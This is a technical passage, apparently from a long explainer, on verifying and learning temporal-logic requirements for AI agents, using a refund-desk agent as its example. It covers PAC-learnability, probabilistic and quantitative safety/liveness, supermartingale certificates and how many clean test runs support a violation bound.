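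A fixed horizon removes the difficulty because very rare events hardly matter within it. If the requirement is F≤10 delivered and p is 1/10,000, even the right queue has only about a 0.1% chance of success, so a wrong guess lowers that chance by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

The finitary formulas are those that are both safety and guarantee properties, the class below all six in the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy. Nearly all of the shop's requirements fall outside this class, including the authentication and settlement rules. The deadline rule G(request → F≤k answer) does too, because a first violation can come arbitrarily late. To make the deadline rule learnable in this sense, the shop has to limit how many steps of the run the rule covers, for example by requiring timely answers only during the first 1,000 steps.

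Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm works for all safety specifications. Their proof uses one specification that can't be learned, whereas Yang and colleagues determine for each formula whether it can be learned.

Both results concern guarantees that hold in every environment, so an algorithm may still learn well in a particular one. But it is impossible to tell from samples alone whether the environment is one of these. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a two-action problem like the queues, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 1/10 to 1/1,000.

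### Giving up one of the conditions

Hahn and colleagues' method drops the limit on the number of samples. Another option is to keep the limit and have the algorithm calculate how close its policy is to optimal. Yang and colleagues describe such a method, by Pranav Ashok and colleagues, which returns a policy with an error bound. However, the bound may be 1, which gives no information about how good the policy is.

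**Knowing more about the environment.** If the shop knows that the probability p in the queue example is at least 1/100, then 459 attempts are enough to reveal the right queue with 99% probability. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists several methods that assume such knowledge. Some require the smallest nonzero transition probability, and one requires the set of possible transitions. Engineers can sometimes justify these assumptions for a machine they built, but a shop probably can't justify them for its customers.

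**Discounting the logic.** *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed *geometric linear temporal logic*, in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. Suppose "eventually delivered" expires with probability 1/100 after each unsuccessful attempt. The right queue then succeeds with probability 0.50 if p is 1/100, but only 0.01 if p is 1/10,000. Very rare events again matter little, so the agent doesn't have to observe them.

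The expiring version is a different objective from F delivered, so the best policy can change. Suppose a third queue delivers at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise deletes the case. The slow but certain queue is best under F delivered, but the third queue is better under the expiring version with p = 1/100, at 0.6 against 0.50. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) also objects that geometric logic has unclear semantics when operators are nested, as they are in the settlement rule.

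Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, explain why discounting helps. They prove that an objective that gives each run a score is PAC-learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted rewards are uniformly continuous because distant rewards add almost nothing to the score. Geometric logic and several automaton-based rewards are also uniformly continuous once their parameters are fixed. A formula gives each run a score of 0 or 1, so it is uniformly continuous only if the first H steps determine the score for some fixed H, which is the condition that defines the finitary class.

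Without discounting, the agent can maximise its average reward per step. For F delivered, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the delivery. A run's average is then 1 if delivery ever happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that such machines exist for reachability and for avoiding bad states, but that no single machine works for GF refund in every environment. A policy that issues refunds frequently with probability slightly below 1 can get a higher average reward than one that issues them rarely but with certainty.

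Earlier work left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that such a machine with finite memory works for every formula of linear temporal logic, although a reward that ignores the past isn't enough in general. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit, but it still doesn't bound the number of samples needed. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies the average-reward approach to tasks that never end.

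If every training conversation ends after H steps and the shop cares only about those steps, all its rules become finitary. The known sample bound grows with at least the cube of H and with the number of states. The bound is manageable for a small grid world, but a language-model agent's state includes the conversation so far, and the number of possible conversations is enormous. The shop could still run the automaton over finished conversations to compute a reward for fine-tuning a language model, but the bound would give it no useful assurance about the result.

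### Expected cost and strict rules

Designers often express a prohibition as a penalty. Littman and colleagues give an example in which no penalty works. An agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state, and it can choose between two routes:

- The first route always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal.
- The second route reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever.

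Only the second route can satisfy the rule. Let the discount factor be 0.8, the reward for reaching the goal 1, and the penalty for each step in a bad state r. If p = 0.1, the second route has the higher expected return whenever r is above 0.16, but if p = 0.3, no penalty is enough. The penalty is multiplied by the expected discounted number of bad steps, which is 0.8 on the first route and 4p on the second. When p = 0.3, the second figure is 1.2, so raising r lowers the second route's return more than the first's.

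The solution is again to add memory. A flag records the first entry into a bad state, and we penalize only that entry. With a penalty of 1 and no discounting, the expected total penalty equals the probability of breaking the rule.

A related method maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Suppose the cost is the number of unauthenticated refunds, and the shop allows an average of 0.1 per run. An agent can meet this constraint by making one such refund in every tenth run or ten in every hundredth run. The constraint implies that at most 10% of runs contain a violation, but the authentication rule allows none. Only a limit of zero expresses the rule, and even that limit permits violations in runs of probability zero. No finite number of clean training runs can confirm that the expected cost is exactly zero. The agent may also break the rule many times while it learns, unless a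 shield blocks the forbidden actions during training.

A strict liveness rule can also leave an agent that earns rewards without an optimal policy. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) considers agents that maximise discounted reward among the policies most likely to satisfy a formula. Suppose the refund agent earns 1 for every step of customer service and 0 for a check-in with its supervisor, and it must check in infinitely often. It can always earn more by postponing the first check-in by another step. Its total reward can get arbitrarily close to the reward for never checking in but can't reach it, so no policy is optimal. If the shop instead requires a check-in at least once every 100 steps, the agent can't keep postponing it, and an optimal policy exists.

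## Requirements that hold with some probability

So far, an agent has had a property only if *all* its runs belong to it. The shop can instead require that a run belong to the property with at least a given probability, such as 99%. The probability that a run belongs to a property is called the property's *satisfaction probability*. Reinforcement learning uses the same measure when it ranks policies by the probability that their runs satisfy a formula. If the probability is 1, the agent satisfies the property *almost surely*. Runs that violate the property may still be possible, but their total probability is zero.

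Suppose the agent escalates an open case with probability 1/4 at every step and otherwise idles. The run "request, idle, idle, …" is possible and breaks the settlement rule. But the probability of n idle steps in a row is (3/4)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the agent satisfies the rule almost surely.

A safety property holds almost surely exactly when it holds on all runs. Any run that violates the property has a finite bad prefix, and the probability of that prefix is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so any possible violation has positive probability. Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) note in *Probably Safe or Live* that this equivalence holds for "always" formulas but fails for "eventually" formulas.

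### Staying clean and trying again

Suppose the agent breaks a safety rule with probability 1/10,000 at each step, whatever happened before. The probability that it has not broken the rule after n steps is 0.9999ⁿ. This is 99% after 100 steps, 37% after 10,000 and 0.005% after 100,000, and it tends to zero as n grows.

Repetition has the opposite effect on a guarantee property. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier outcomes, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 67% after 5 attempts and 99% after 20, and it approaches 100% as n grows.

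Suppose each attempt takes 100 steps and the agent stops at its first success. An attempt is clean with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.990. The figures below assume that violations don't affect success.

| Attempts allowed | Task completed | Completed without a violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 65.5% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 86.0% | 4.3% |
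| 20 | 98.8% | 94.3% | 4.7% |
| no limit | 100% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

More attempts raise both the completion rate and the violation rate. This tradeoff may be acceptable for a single task, but the shop's agent receives new tasks forever. With no limit on attempts, it completes every task almost surely, but the probability of completing 100 tasks without a violation is 0.7%. Over an endless run, the agent satisfies the recurrence requirement with probability 1 and the safety requirement with probability 0.

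Lowering the violation rate to one in a million steps would raise the probability that the rule holds over the period from 0.7% to about 95%, but the probability that it holds forever would still be zero. That long-run probability is positive only if the chance of a violation at each step shrinks fast enough, as the chance of escalation did in an earlier example. The shop can state a period over which the rule must hold, or use an enforcer that makes the violation impossible.

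### When errors come together

Both calculations assume that the past doesn't change the odds. Suppose instead that the agent always solves 20% of tasks and never solves the other 80%. The first attempt still succeeds 20% of the time, but making twenty attempts at a task doesn't raise the chance of solving it.

Violations can also cluster. If 1% of runs start with a faulty configuration that causes a violation at one step in 100, and the other runs never violate the rule, the average rate is again 1/10,000 per step. After 10,000 steps, 99% of runs are clean instead of 37%. Runs average one violation in both cases, but the faulty runs contain about 100 each.

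Real agents show such correlation. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, which measures what AI models can do. All attempts had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of runs, whereas about 60% would be expected if attempts were independent. Retrying therefore helps less than the formula 1 − 0.8ⁿ implies.

One error can also make the next more likely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points to a known result about imitation learning, where a policy copies recorded behaviour. If a mistake leads the policy into situations outside its training data, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T² instead of T. The survey suggests that blocking an agent's action might have this effect, but none of the studies it covers tests this.

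### Why only the possible steps matter in a finite chain

A *Markov chain* is a set of states with fixed probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current one. ProbGuard, a monitor described in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, learns such a chain from recorded runs and warns of likely violations. In driving scenarios, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms.

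In a finite chain, call a set of states a *closed group* if its states can all reach one another and no step leads out of it. Every run almost surely enters a closed group and then visits all its states infinitely often:

1. From every state, some path leads to a closed group. There are finitely many states, so there is a number m of steps and a probability c > 0 such that, from any state, the run enters a closed group within m steps with probability at least c.
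2. The probability of staying outside for km steps is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which tends to zero.
3. The same argument applies inside the group to each of its states, since every other state has a path to it.

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, use a more general statement called Orey's theorem. If, from every state in a set A, the probability of later reaching a set B is at least some fixed positive number, then a run that visits A infinitely often almost surely visits B infinitely often. In a finite chain, it is enough that B is reachable from every state in A, because the smallest of finitely many positive probabilities is positive.

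To apply this to a temporal requirement, we run a deterministic automaton for the requirement alongside the chain, as in reinforcement learning. The requirements in each class then become questions about reaching or avoiding certain states of the combined chain.

| Class | The satisfaction probability is the probability of |
|---|---|
| Safety | never reaching a state where the prefix is bad |
| Guarantee | reaching a state where the prefix is good |
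| Obligation | reaching a closed group whose automaton nodes are accepting |
| Recurrence | reaching a closed group with at least one accepting node |
| Persistence | reaching a closed group with no rejecting node |
| Reactivity | reaching a closed group that, for each pair "GF a → GF b", contains a b-state or no a-state |

The agent satisfies the requirement almost surely if it can't reach a closed group of the wrong kind. Suppose that at each step the agent answers the open request with probability 0.2, hangs forever with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays as it is. After every answer, a new request arrives. Any given request gets an answer with probability 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, if the agent is still running when it arrives. But the only closed group is the hung state, so the agent satisfies the settlement rule with probability 0. Reducing the chance of hanging from 0.01 to 0.0001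 delays the failure, but the probability of satisfying the rule is still 0. The exact step probabilities affect the result only when the agent can reach both good and bad closed groups.

The exit check in *Agentproof*, described earlier, implies a stronger result when the arrows have probabilities. If every state in a finite workflow has a path to an exit and every arrow has a fixed positive probability, the workflow reaches an exit almost surely, without the strong-fairness assumption.

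In an infinite chain, knowing which steps are possible isn't enough to tell whether a requirement holds almost surely. Abate and Ichtchenko describe a casino where a gambler starts with one dollar and bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. A gambler in debt can keep borrowing to bet, but then wins each toss with probability only (1 − ε)/2. A gambler who is one dollar in debt gets back to zero with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or 0.82 for ε = 0.1. Every gambler almost surely does this only finitely many times and then stays in debt for good. With ε = 0, the same steps are possible, but the gambler almost surely gets out of debt infinitely often. An agent whose state includes an ever-growing conversation is more like the casino than a finite chain.

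### Safety and liveness for probabilities

A log contains one run and no probabilities, so it can't show that an agent exceeds a 1% limit on violations. Katoen and colleagues therefore define safety and liveness for *probabilistic trees*. Such a tree contains all the agent's possible futures, with a probability on every branch, and a prefix is the part of the tree up to some finite depth. A property is a set of trees:

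- It is a safety property if every tree outside it has a finite-depth prefix with no continuation in the property.
- It is a liveness property if every finite-depth tree has a continuation in the property.

These definitions make the difference between "at most" and "below" important.

| Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|
| The probability of ever paying an unauthenticated refund is at most 1% | safety |
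| The probability of ever paying an unauthenticated refund is below 1% | neither |
| The agent eventually escalates with probability at least 99% | liveness |
| ¬refund U authenticate holds with probability at least 99% | neither |

A requirement that the probability of a violation be at most 1% is a safety property. If the true probability exceeds 1%, the probability of a violation within some finite number of steps also exceeds 1%, so a finite-depth tree of runs refutes the requirement. A requirement that the probability be below 1% is not a safety property. Suppose an agent commits its first violation at step 1 with probability 0.5%, at step 2 with probability 0.25%, and so on, halving each time. The total is exactly 1%, which breaks the requirement, but at every finite depth the total is still below 1%, and the rest of the tree could be free of violations. This requirement isn't a liveness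 property either, because if 2% of runs in a finite tree have already broken the rule, no continuation of the tree can satisfy it.

The Alpern–Schneider decomposition still holds, with the same two parts and the same proof. The closure of P is now the set of trees in which every finite-depth prefix can be extended to a tree in P. For the last requirement in the table, taking the closure replaces U with W, as it does without probabilities, and gives "¬refund W authenticate holds with probability at least 99%".

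Katoen and colleagues also state that the intersection of two liveness properties is a liveness property unless it is empty. This is wrong, because the earlier construction of the authentication rule as the intersection of two liveness properties also works for trees. The decomposition doesn't depend on their claim.

### Certificates for avoiding and arriving

For a large or infinite chain, a *supermartingale certificate* can replace a search. It is the probabilistic counterpart of invariants and ranking functions. The certificate assigns each state a non-negative number that may rise on a given step, but whose *expected* value after each step is never higher than its current value.

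To bound the chance of reaching a bad state, we need a certificate V that is at least 1 in every bad state and doesn't rise in expectation before the run reaches one. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most the starting value of V. If it were greater, and we stopped the run on first reaching a bad state, the expected value of V would rise above its starting value. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses this bound, known as Ville's inequality.

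Suppose three requests are open at the shop. Each step adds a request with probability 1/3 or settles one with probability 2/3, and the desk closes once none are left. To bound the probability that the number of open requests ever reaches 10, let V = 2ᵇ/2¹⁰ when b requests are open. The next value is 2V with probability 1/3 and V/2 with probability 2/3, which averages to V. V is 1/128 at the start and 1 at 10 requests, so the probability of reaching 10 is at most 1/128, or about 0.78%. The exact probability is 7/1,023, or about 0.68%.

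Some systems have no such certificate because they almost surely reach a bad state eventually. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) therefore lets the expected value rise by up to c per step. If the starting value is at most γ, the probability of a violation within T steps is at most γ + cT. For the agent that breaks a rule at one step in 10,000, the value can be 0 before a violation and 1 afterwards, so γ = 0 and c = 1/10,000. The bound is then 1% for 100 steps and 100% for 10,000 steps, although the true probability for 10,000 steps is 63%.

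Proving that a run eventually arrives somewhere takes a different certificate. One of the rules that Abate and Ichtchenko use requires a function W that is zero exactly at the goal and doesn't rise in expectation before the run gets there. From any value up to R, W must also have at least some fixed positive chance of dropping by at least some fixed amount, where both may depend on R. The run then reaches the goal almost surely:

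1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches R is at most its starting value divided by R. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) states the safety bound in this form, as starting value over threshold.
2. While W stays below R, a long enough streak of drops would bring it to zero. Such a streak always has at least some fixed positive chance, so it almost surely happens if W stays below R.
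3. The probability of never arriving is therefore at most the starting value divided by R. This holds for every R, so the probability is zero.

For the refund desk, W can be the number of open requests. It drops by 1 with probability 2/3 at each step, so the desk almost surely closes. The proof still works if new requests and settlements are equally likely, because the expected value of W then stays constant and W drops with probability 1/2 at each step, but the expected time until closing is infinite.

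Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extended these certificates to the whole Manna–Pnueli hierarchy. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) covered reactivity properties that hold almost surely. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues covered properties that hold with at least a given probability, and automated the search for certificates when the system is described by polynomial inequalities. But a system could satisfy its requirement without having either kind of certificate. Abate and Ichtchenko solved this problem for chains with countably many states by reducing reactivity to avoiding and reaching sets of states.

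The requirement GF request → GF answer lets the agent stop answering only if requests eventually stop. The proof needs a region I in which the run probably stays forever, and a region J inside I that contains no requests. From any state in J, the chance of another request must be at most some fixed number below 1. The proof must also show that, from every state in I, the run almost surely reaches an answer, reaches J or leaves I.

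A run that stays in I therefore keeps reaching answers or J. If it reaches answers infinitely often, it satisfies the requirement. If it reaches J infinitely often, each visit carries a fixed chance that no request ever comes again, so requests almost surely stop, which also satisfies the requirement. The satisfaction probability is at least the probability of staying in I. Certificates of the first kind bound the chance of leaving I and the chance of a new request from J, and a certificate of the second kind proves that a run staying in I keeps reaching answers or J. Abate and Ichtchenko prove that suitable regions and certificates always exist and can bring the bound as close to the true probability as desired, but they do not prove that anyone can find them.

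### How many clean trials support a bound

A certificate needs the transition probabilities, or at least limits on them, and nobody can derive these for a language model from its code. The shop can instead run n test conversations and count violations. If each conversation breaks the rule independently with probability u, the probability of no violations is (1 − u)ⁿ. When the test finds none, setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives the upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence. The limit is approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3, and this approximation is called the *rule of three*. For example, 300 conversations without a violation support a limit of about 1%.

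| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials, 90% confidence | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the figure of 45 for testing learned controllers, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 for automated document processing. If one violation occurs, the shop would need about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

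A confidence of 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, at most 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of the evidence by comparing how likely the result is under two possible rates. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it barely distinguishes those two rates.

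Kaur's calculation also shows that fewer tests can be enough if each one better distinguishes faulty agents from sound ones. Suppose an attack makes a faulty agent break the rule 90% of the time and a sound agent 10% of the time. A failed attack is then nine times as likely if the agent is sound. An attack that works equally often on both provides no evidence about whether an agent is sound, however high its success rate.

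The rule of three also assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Suppose the shop reaches 2,995 trials by running 599 scripted conversations five times each. If repeated runs always agree, it has 599 independent trials, which support a limit of 0.5% rather than 0.1%. Customers who look for weaknesses may also write requests unlike any in the test.

### What a fixed trial length leaves open

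Suppose the shop's 2,995 independent conversations last 100 steps each and none breaks the rule. This result supports the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 conversations breaks the rule *within 100 steps*, but an agent that always breaks it at step 101 would pass the same test.

For a guarantee property, success in a short trial carries over to longer runs. If 299 out of 299 requests get an answer within 100 steps, the shop can claim at 95% confidence that at least 99% of such requests eventually get one, because extra steps can't undo an answer. A trial in which no answer comes is inconclusive. The settlement rule also covers all future requests, so no trial of fixed length can give an upper or lower bound on the probability that the rule is satisfied.

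To extend the result of a clean safety test beyond step 100, the shop has to assume something about the *hazard*, the chance of failure at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard were constant, a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 per 100 steps would leave at least 90% of runs clean after 10,000 steps. Most evidence on how hazards change comes from studies of whether agents complete tasks, not whether they break rules.

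METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing in the next minute of human time, is constant. The length at which agents succeed 80% of the time should then be about a third of the length at which they succeed half the time. METR found that it was four to six times shorter, and Ord later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

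Zhao shows that these success curves can't establish whether the hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per step and half have a constant hazard of 0.1%. The average hazard among surviving runs is 0.55% at first, but it falls to 0.11% after 500 steps because nearly all the remaining runs are on the easier tasks.

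Zhao uses the agreement between repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. For five frontier models in an earlier METR data release, the results are evidence against a constant or falling hazard, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard rises during long runs and that success collapses beyond the lengths benchmarks usually test. If rule violations follow the same pattern, extrapolating from short conversations would make the agent look safer than it is.

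A tester who assumes nothing about the hazard needs 2,995 trials of 10,000 steps each without a violation, or about 30 million steps in total, to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of a violation in a run of that length.

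## Requirements measured by degree

A satisfaction probability describes an agent as a whole, but each run still either meets the requirement or breaks it. The safe success rate, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats as the main measure of enforcement, also counts each run as a success or a failure. The shop may want to know more about a run, such as how long customers waited or how much the run cost. A *quantitative property* gives every run a value, usually a number. An ordinary property is the special case whose only values are 1 (the run meets the requirement) and 0 (it doesn't).

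Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend the theory of safety and liveness to these properties. They ask which claims about a run's value a monitor can refute after seeing only a prefix.

### Maximum and average response time

Let the response time of a request be the number of steps until the next answer. A request that arrives while another is open counts as part of the open one. Suppose a log contains three requests, answered after 3, 5 and 8 steps, and nothing is open now. The run can continue in many ways:

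| What happens next | Maximum response time | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| No further requests | 8 | 5.33 |
| Every later request waits 1 step | 8 | 1 |
| Every later request waits 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
| The next request never gets an answer | ∞ | ∞ |

The log already refutes the claim that the maximum is at most 7. It doesn't refute the claim that the maximum is at most 10, but if that claim is wrong, some request will wait more than 10 steps and the monitor will detect it. The monitor can therefore refute any wrong "at most v" claim after finitely many steps, but it can never refute a wrong claim that the maximum is *at least* 10, because a later request may always wait that long.

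No prefix can refute either kind of claim about the average, because enough later requests can outweigh a log of any length. The average so far is 16/3, or 5.33, but ten more requests with one-step waits would lower it to 2, and ten with 20-step waits would raise it to 16.6. The running average may also keep fluctuating, so Henzinger and colleagues define the long-run average as its limit inferior, the lowest value it keeps returning to.

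### Safety and liveness for values

For a prefix u, let best(u) be the least upper bound of the values of all runs that begin with u. Let Φ(w) be the value of run w, and let ⊤ be the top value. If the values are numbers, the definitions are:

- Φ is *safe* if, for every run w and every value v with Φ(w) < v, some prefix u of w has best(u) < v.
- Φ is *live* if, for every run w with Φ(w) < ⊤, there is a value v > Φ(w) such that best(u) ≥ v for every prefix u of w.

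A requirement is a safety property if, for every threshold v that a run's value is below, some prefix of the run rules out reaching v. It is a liveness property if every run below the top value is also below some threshold v that none of its prefixes rules out. The general definitions also allow values that can't all be compared, by replacing "below v" with "not at least v".

If the only values are 0 and 1, the only claim that can be wrong is "the value is at least 1", made about a run with value 0. Safety then requires that run to have a bad prefix, meaning one whose every continuation has value 0. Liveness requires every prefix of that run to have a continuation with value 1, which rules out bad prefixes. This works only if 1 is the top value, even when no run reaches it. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) normally uses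 the least upper bound of the values that occur as the top value, so the empty set, which gives every run the value 0, would count as live.

The definitions cover "at least" claims, but the shop prefers short waits, so we reverse the order and treat a shorter wait as a higher value. The maximum response time is then safe, while the average response time is live in either order.

A property that assigns a number to each run is safe exactly when, for every v, the runs with value at least v form an ordinary safety property. For the maximum response time, these sets are the deadline requirements G(request → F≤k answer), one for each k. They don't include the requirement that the maximum be finite, which isn't a safety property.

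A quantitative property can be live even if some prefixes rule out the top value. For example, on a scale that goes up to 2, a prefix may limit all its continuations to values below 1. The property can still be live if those values get arbitrarily close to 1, because each continuation could have had a higher value. If every prefix u has a continuation that attains best(u), however, a property is live exactly when every prefix has a continuation with the top value.

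### Splitting a value into two parts

The safety closure of Φ assigns each run w the greatest lower bound of best(u) over its prefixes u. This is the limit of the upper bounds a monitor could report as the run unfolds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that every Φ is the minimum, run by run, of its safety closure and a live property Ψ. Ψ has the same value as Φ on runs where the closure differs from Φ, and the top value on all other runs. When the only values are 0 and 1, the closure and Ψ are the two parts of the original decomposition.

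Suppose the shop gives a run 0 points if any customer waits more than 10 steps, and otherwise 10 minus the long-run average wait. The best possible score is 9, which a run without requests also receives.

- The safety closure is 9 if every wait is within the limit and 0 otherwise.
- The live part is 10 minus the average if every wait is within the limit and 9 otherwise.

A run with waits of 3, 5 and 8 and no later requests scores 4.67, the minimum of 9 and 4.67. The safety part acts as a deadline monitor, and the live part contains everything that depends on the average.

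### The hierarchy for values

The four operators used to build the Manna–Pnueli classes also have quantitative counterparts. We give each finite log a number instead of accepting or rejecting it, then combine the numbers along the run. Suppose the refund desk has room for 10 open cases, and each log's number is the count of free places when the log ends. The desk starts with all 10 places free, drops to 2 during a rush, and then varies between 5 and 7 forever.

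| Value of the run | In the example | Corresponding class |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest number (Inf) | 2 | safety |
| The highest number (Sup) | 10 | guarantee |
| The highest level it keeps returning to (LimSup) | 7 | recurrence |
| The lowest level it keeps returning to (LimInf) | 5 | persistence |

If the numbers are only 0 and 1, the four rows are the original operators A, E, R and P. The safe properties are exactly those of the Inf form. Properties of the Sup form are *co-safe*, meaning that every wrong "at most" claim is refuted by some prefix. Any property of either form can also be written in both LimSup and LimInf form. For example, if we replace each number with the lowest so far, the sequence never rises, so its limit is the Inf value.

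The persistence properties are exactly the countable unions of safety properties. Boker and colleagues prove one direction of the analogous claim for LimInf properties, that each is the least upper bound of countably many safe properties, but they only conjecture the converse.

### Discounted sums and long-run averages

Suppose a supervisor rates every step of a run as good (1) or bad (0), and the shop wants a single score for an agent that works indefinitely. A discounted sum weights the ratings by powers of γ, as in reinforcement learning, while a long-run average gives every step equal weight. The two can rank agents in opposite ways:

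| Score | 100 bad steps, then only good ones | 100 good steps, then only bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 0.0003 | 9.9997 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | 904.8 | 95.2 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the first 44 ratings determine the sum to within 0.1, because later ratings together can add at most 0.097. With γ = 0.99, the same precision takes 688 ratings. Discounted sums are therefore uniformly continuous, which is the condition that made objectives learnable from a limited number of samples. Boker and colleagues call such properties *discounting* and prove that a numerical property is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe.

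The shop can therefore measure a discounted score from a finite test, but the score hardly reflects the agent's later behaviour. With infinitely many ratings, the long-run average depends only on later behaviour, so no finite test can bound it without further assumptions. The average response time is unaffected by a finite opening stretch only if requests keep arriving, although Boker and colleagues claim that it is never affected. In the run with waits of 3, 5 and 8 and no later requests, removing the first request raises the average from 5.33 to 6.5.

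For a continuing agent, the shop could instead require at least 95% good steps in every stretch of 1,000 steps. This is a safety property, since the first stretch that falls short violates it, and the requirement applies as strictly to late steps as to early ones.

Neither score suits a strict prohibition. If an agent pays unauthenticated refunds at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 11 in the first 1,024 steps and infinitely many overall, yet its long-run average of violations is 0. Discounting barely penalizes late violations. Henzinger and colleagues describe a *discounted safety* score that gives 1 to a compliant run and 1 − 2^-n to a run whose shortest bad prefix has n events. A violation at the second event scores 0.75, but one at the tenth scores 0.999. The later paper prints the score for a violating run as 2^-n, which must be a slip, because very late violations would then score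 close to 0 and the property wouldn't be discounting.

### Automata that compute values

A *quantitative automaton* is a finite graph whose arrows carry numbers called weights. A fixed rule combines the sequence of weights along each path into one value. If a run allows several paths, its value is the least upper bound of their values. Boker and colleagues studied the common rules and found that two of them always give safe properties.

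| Rule for combining weights | Always safe? | Deciding whether a given automaton is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest weight (Inf) | yes | no check needed |
| Discounted sum | yes | no check needed |
| Highest weight, LimSup or LimInf | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | no | possible with exponential memory, and PSPACE-hard |

For all these rules, deciding whether an automaton is live is PSPACE-complete, and splitting an automaton into a safe one and a live one takes polynomial time. Boker and colleagues report that most of their procedures are already implemented.

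Suppose an automaton computes the long-run share of steps that are refunds, but an escalation moves it to a node where every weight is 0. The best value still possible is 1 before an escalation and 0 afterwards. We build the safety closure by replacing each arrow's weight with the best value possible from the node it leads to, then taking the lowest weight along the run. The result is 1 if the agent never escalates and 0 if it does.

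The original automaton is neither safe nor live. It is not safe because an agent that idles forever scores 0, although no prefix of its run rules out a score of 1. It is not live because an agent that escalates also scores 0, and some prefix of its run rules out any higher score.

Safety can be tested by checking whether an automaton gives every run the same value as its closure does. No algorithm can decide in general whether two long-run-average automata agree on every run. For the safety test, however, Boker and colleagues use the closure's special structure to reduce the problem to whether an automaton gives a single value to all runs, which an algorithm can decide.

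### Monitoring with a margin of error

A monitor can handle more properties if it only has to be approximately right. Henzinger and colleagues call a property *α-safe* if, whenever a run's value is below v, some prefix of the run guarantees a value below v + α. Equivalently, the safety closure never exceeds the property by more than α. They define *β-co-safe* symmetrically, for lower bounds.

If a property with finite values is both α-safe and β-co-safe, then for any error δ greater than α + β, a monitor with finitely many states can report the value to within δ. The monitor reads the log until the remaining possible values are close enough together, then reports one of them and stops. Finitely many states are enough because only finitely many logs leave too wide a range. That number can still be large, since 44 ratings of good or bad can form about 17.6 trillion logs. A practical monitor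 for the discounted sum would keep a rounded running total instead.

Suppose the shop adds a bonus to the discounted sum, equal to 0.2 times the long-run average rating. No prefix reveals anything about the bonus, so the new score is 0.2-safe and 0.2-co-safe, and the theorem guarantees a finite monitor for any error above 0.4. A monitor can do better, because only the bonus stays uncertain and its range is just 0.2. In their abstract, Henzinger and colleagues claim "arbitrarily precise" monitoring for approximately safe and co-safe properties, but the theorem supports this only if α and β can be as small as we like.

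The average response time has no such approximation, because after any prefix it may still turn out to be anything from 1 to infinity.

### Margins in signal temporal logic

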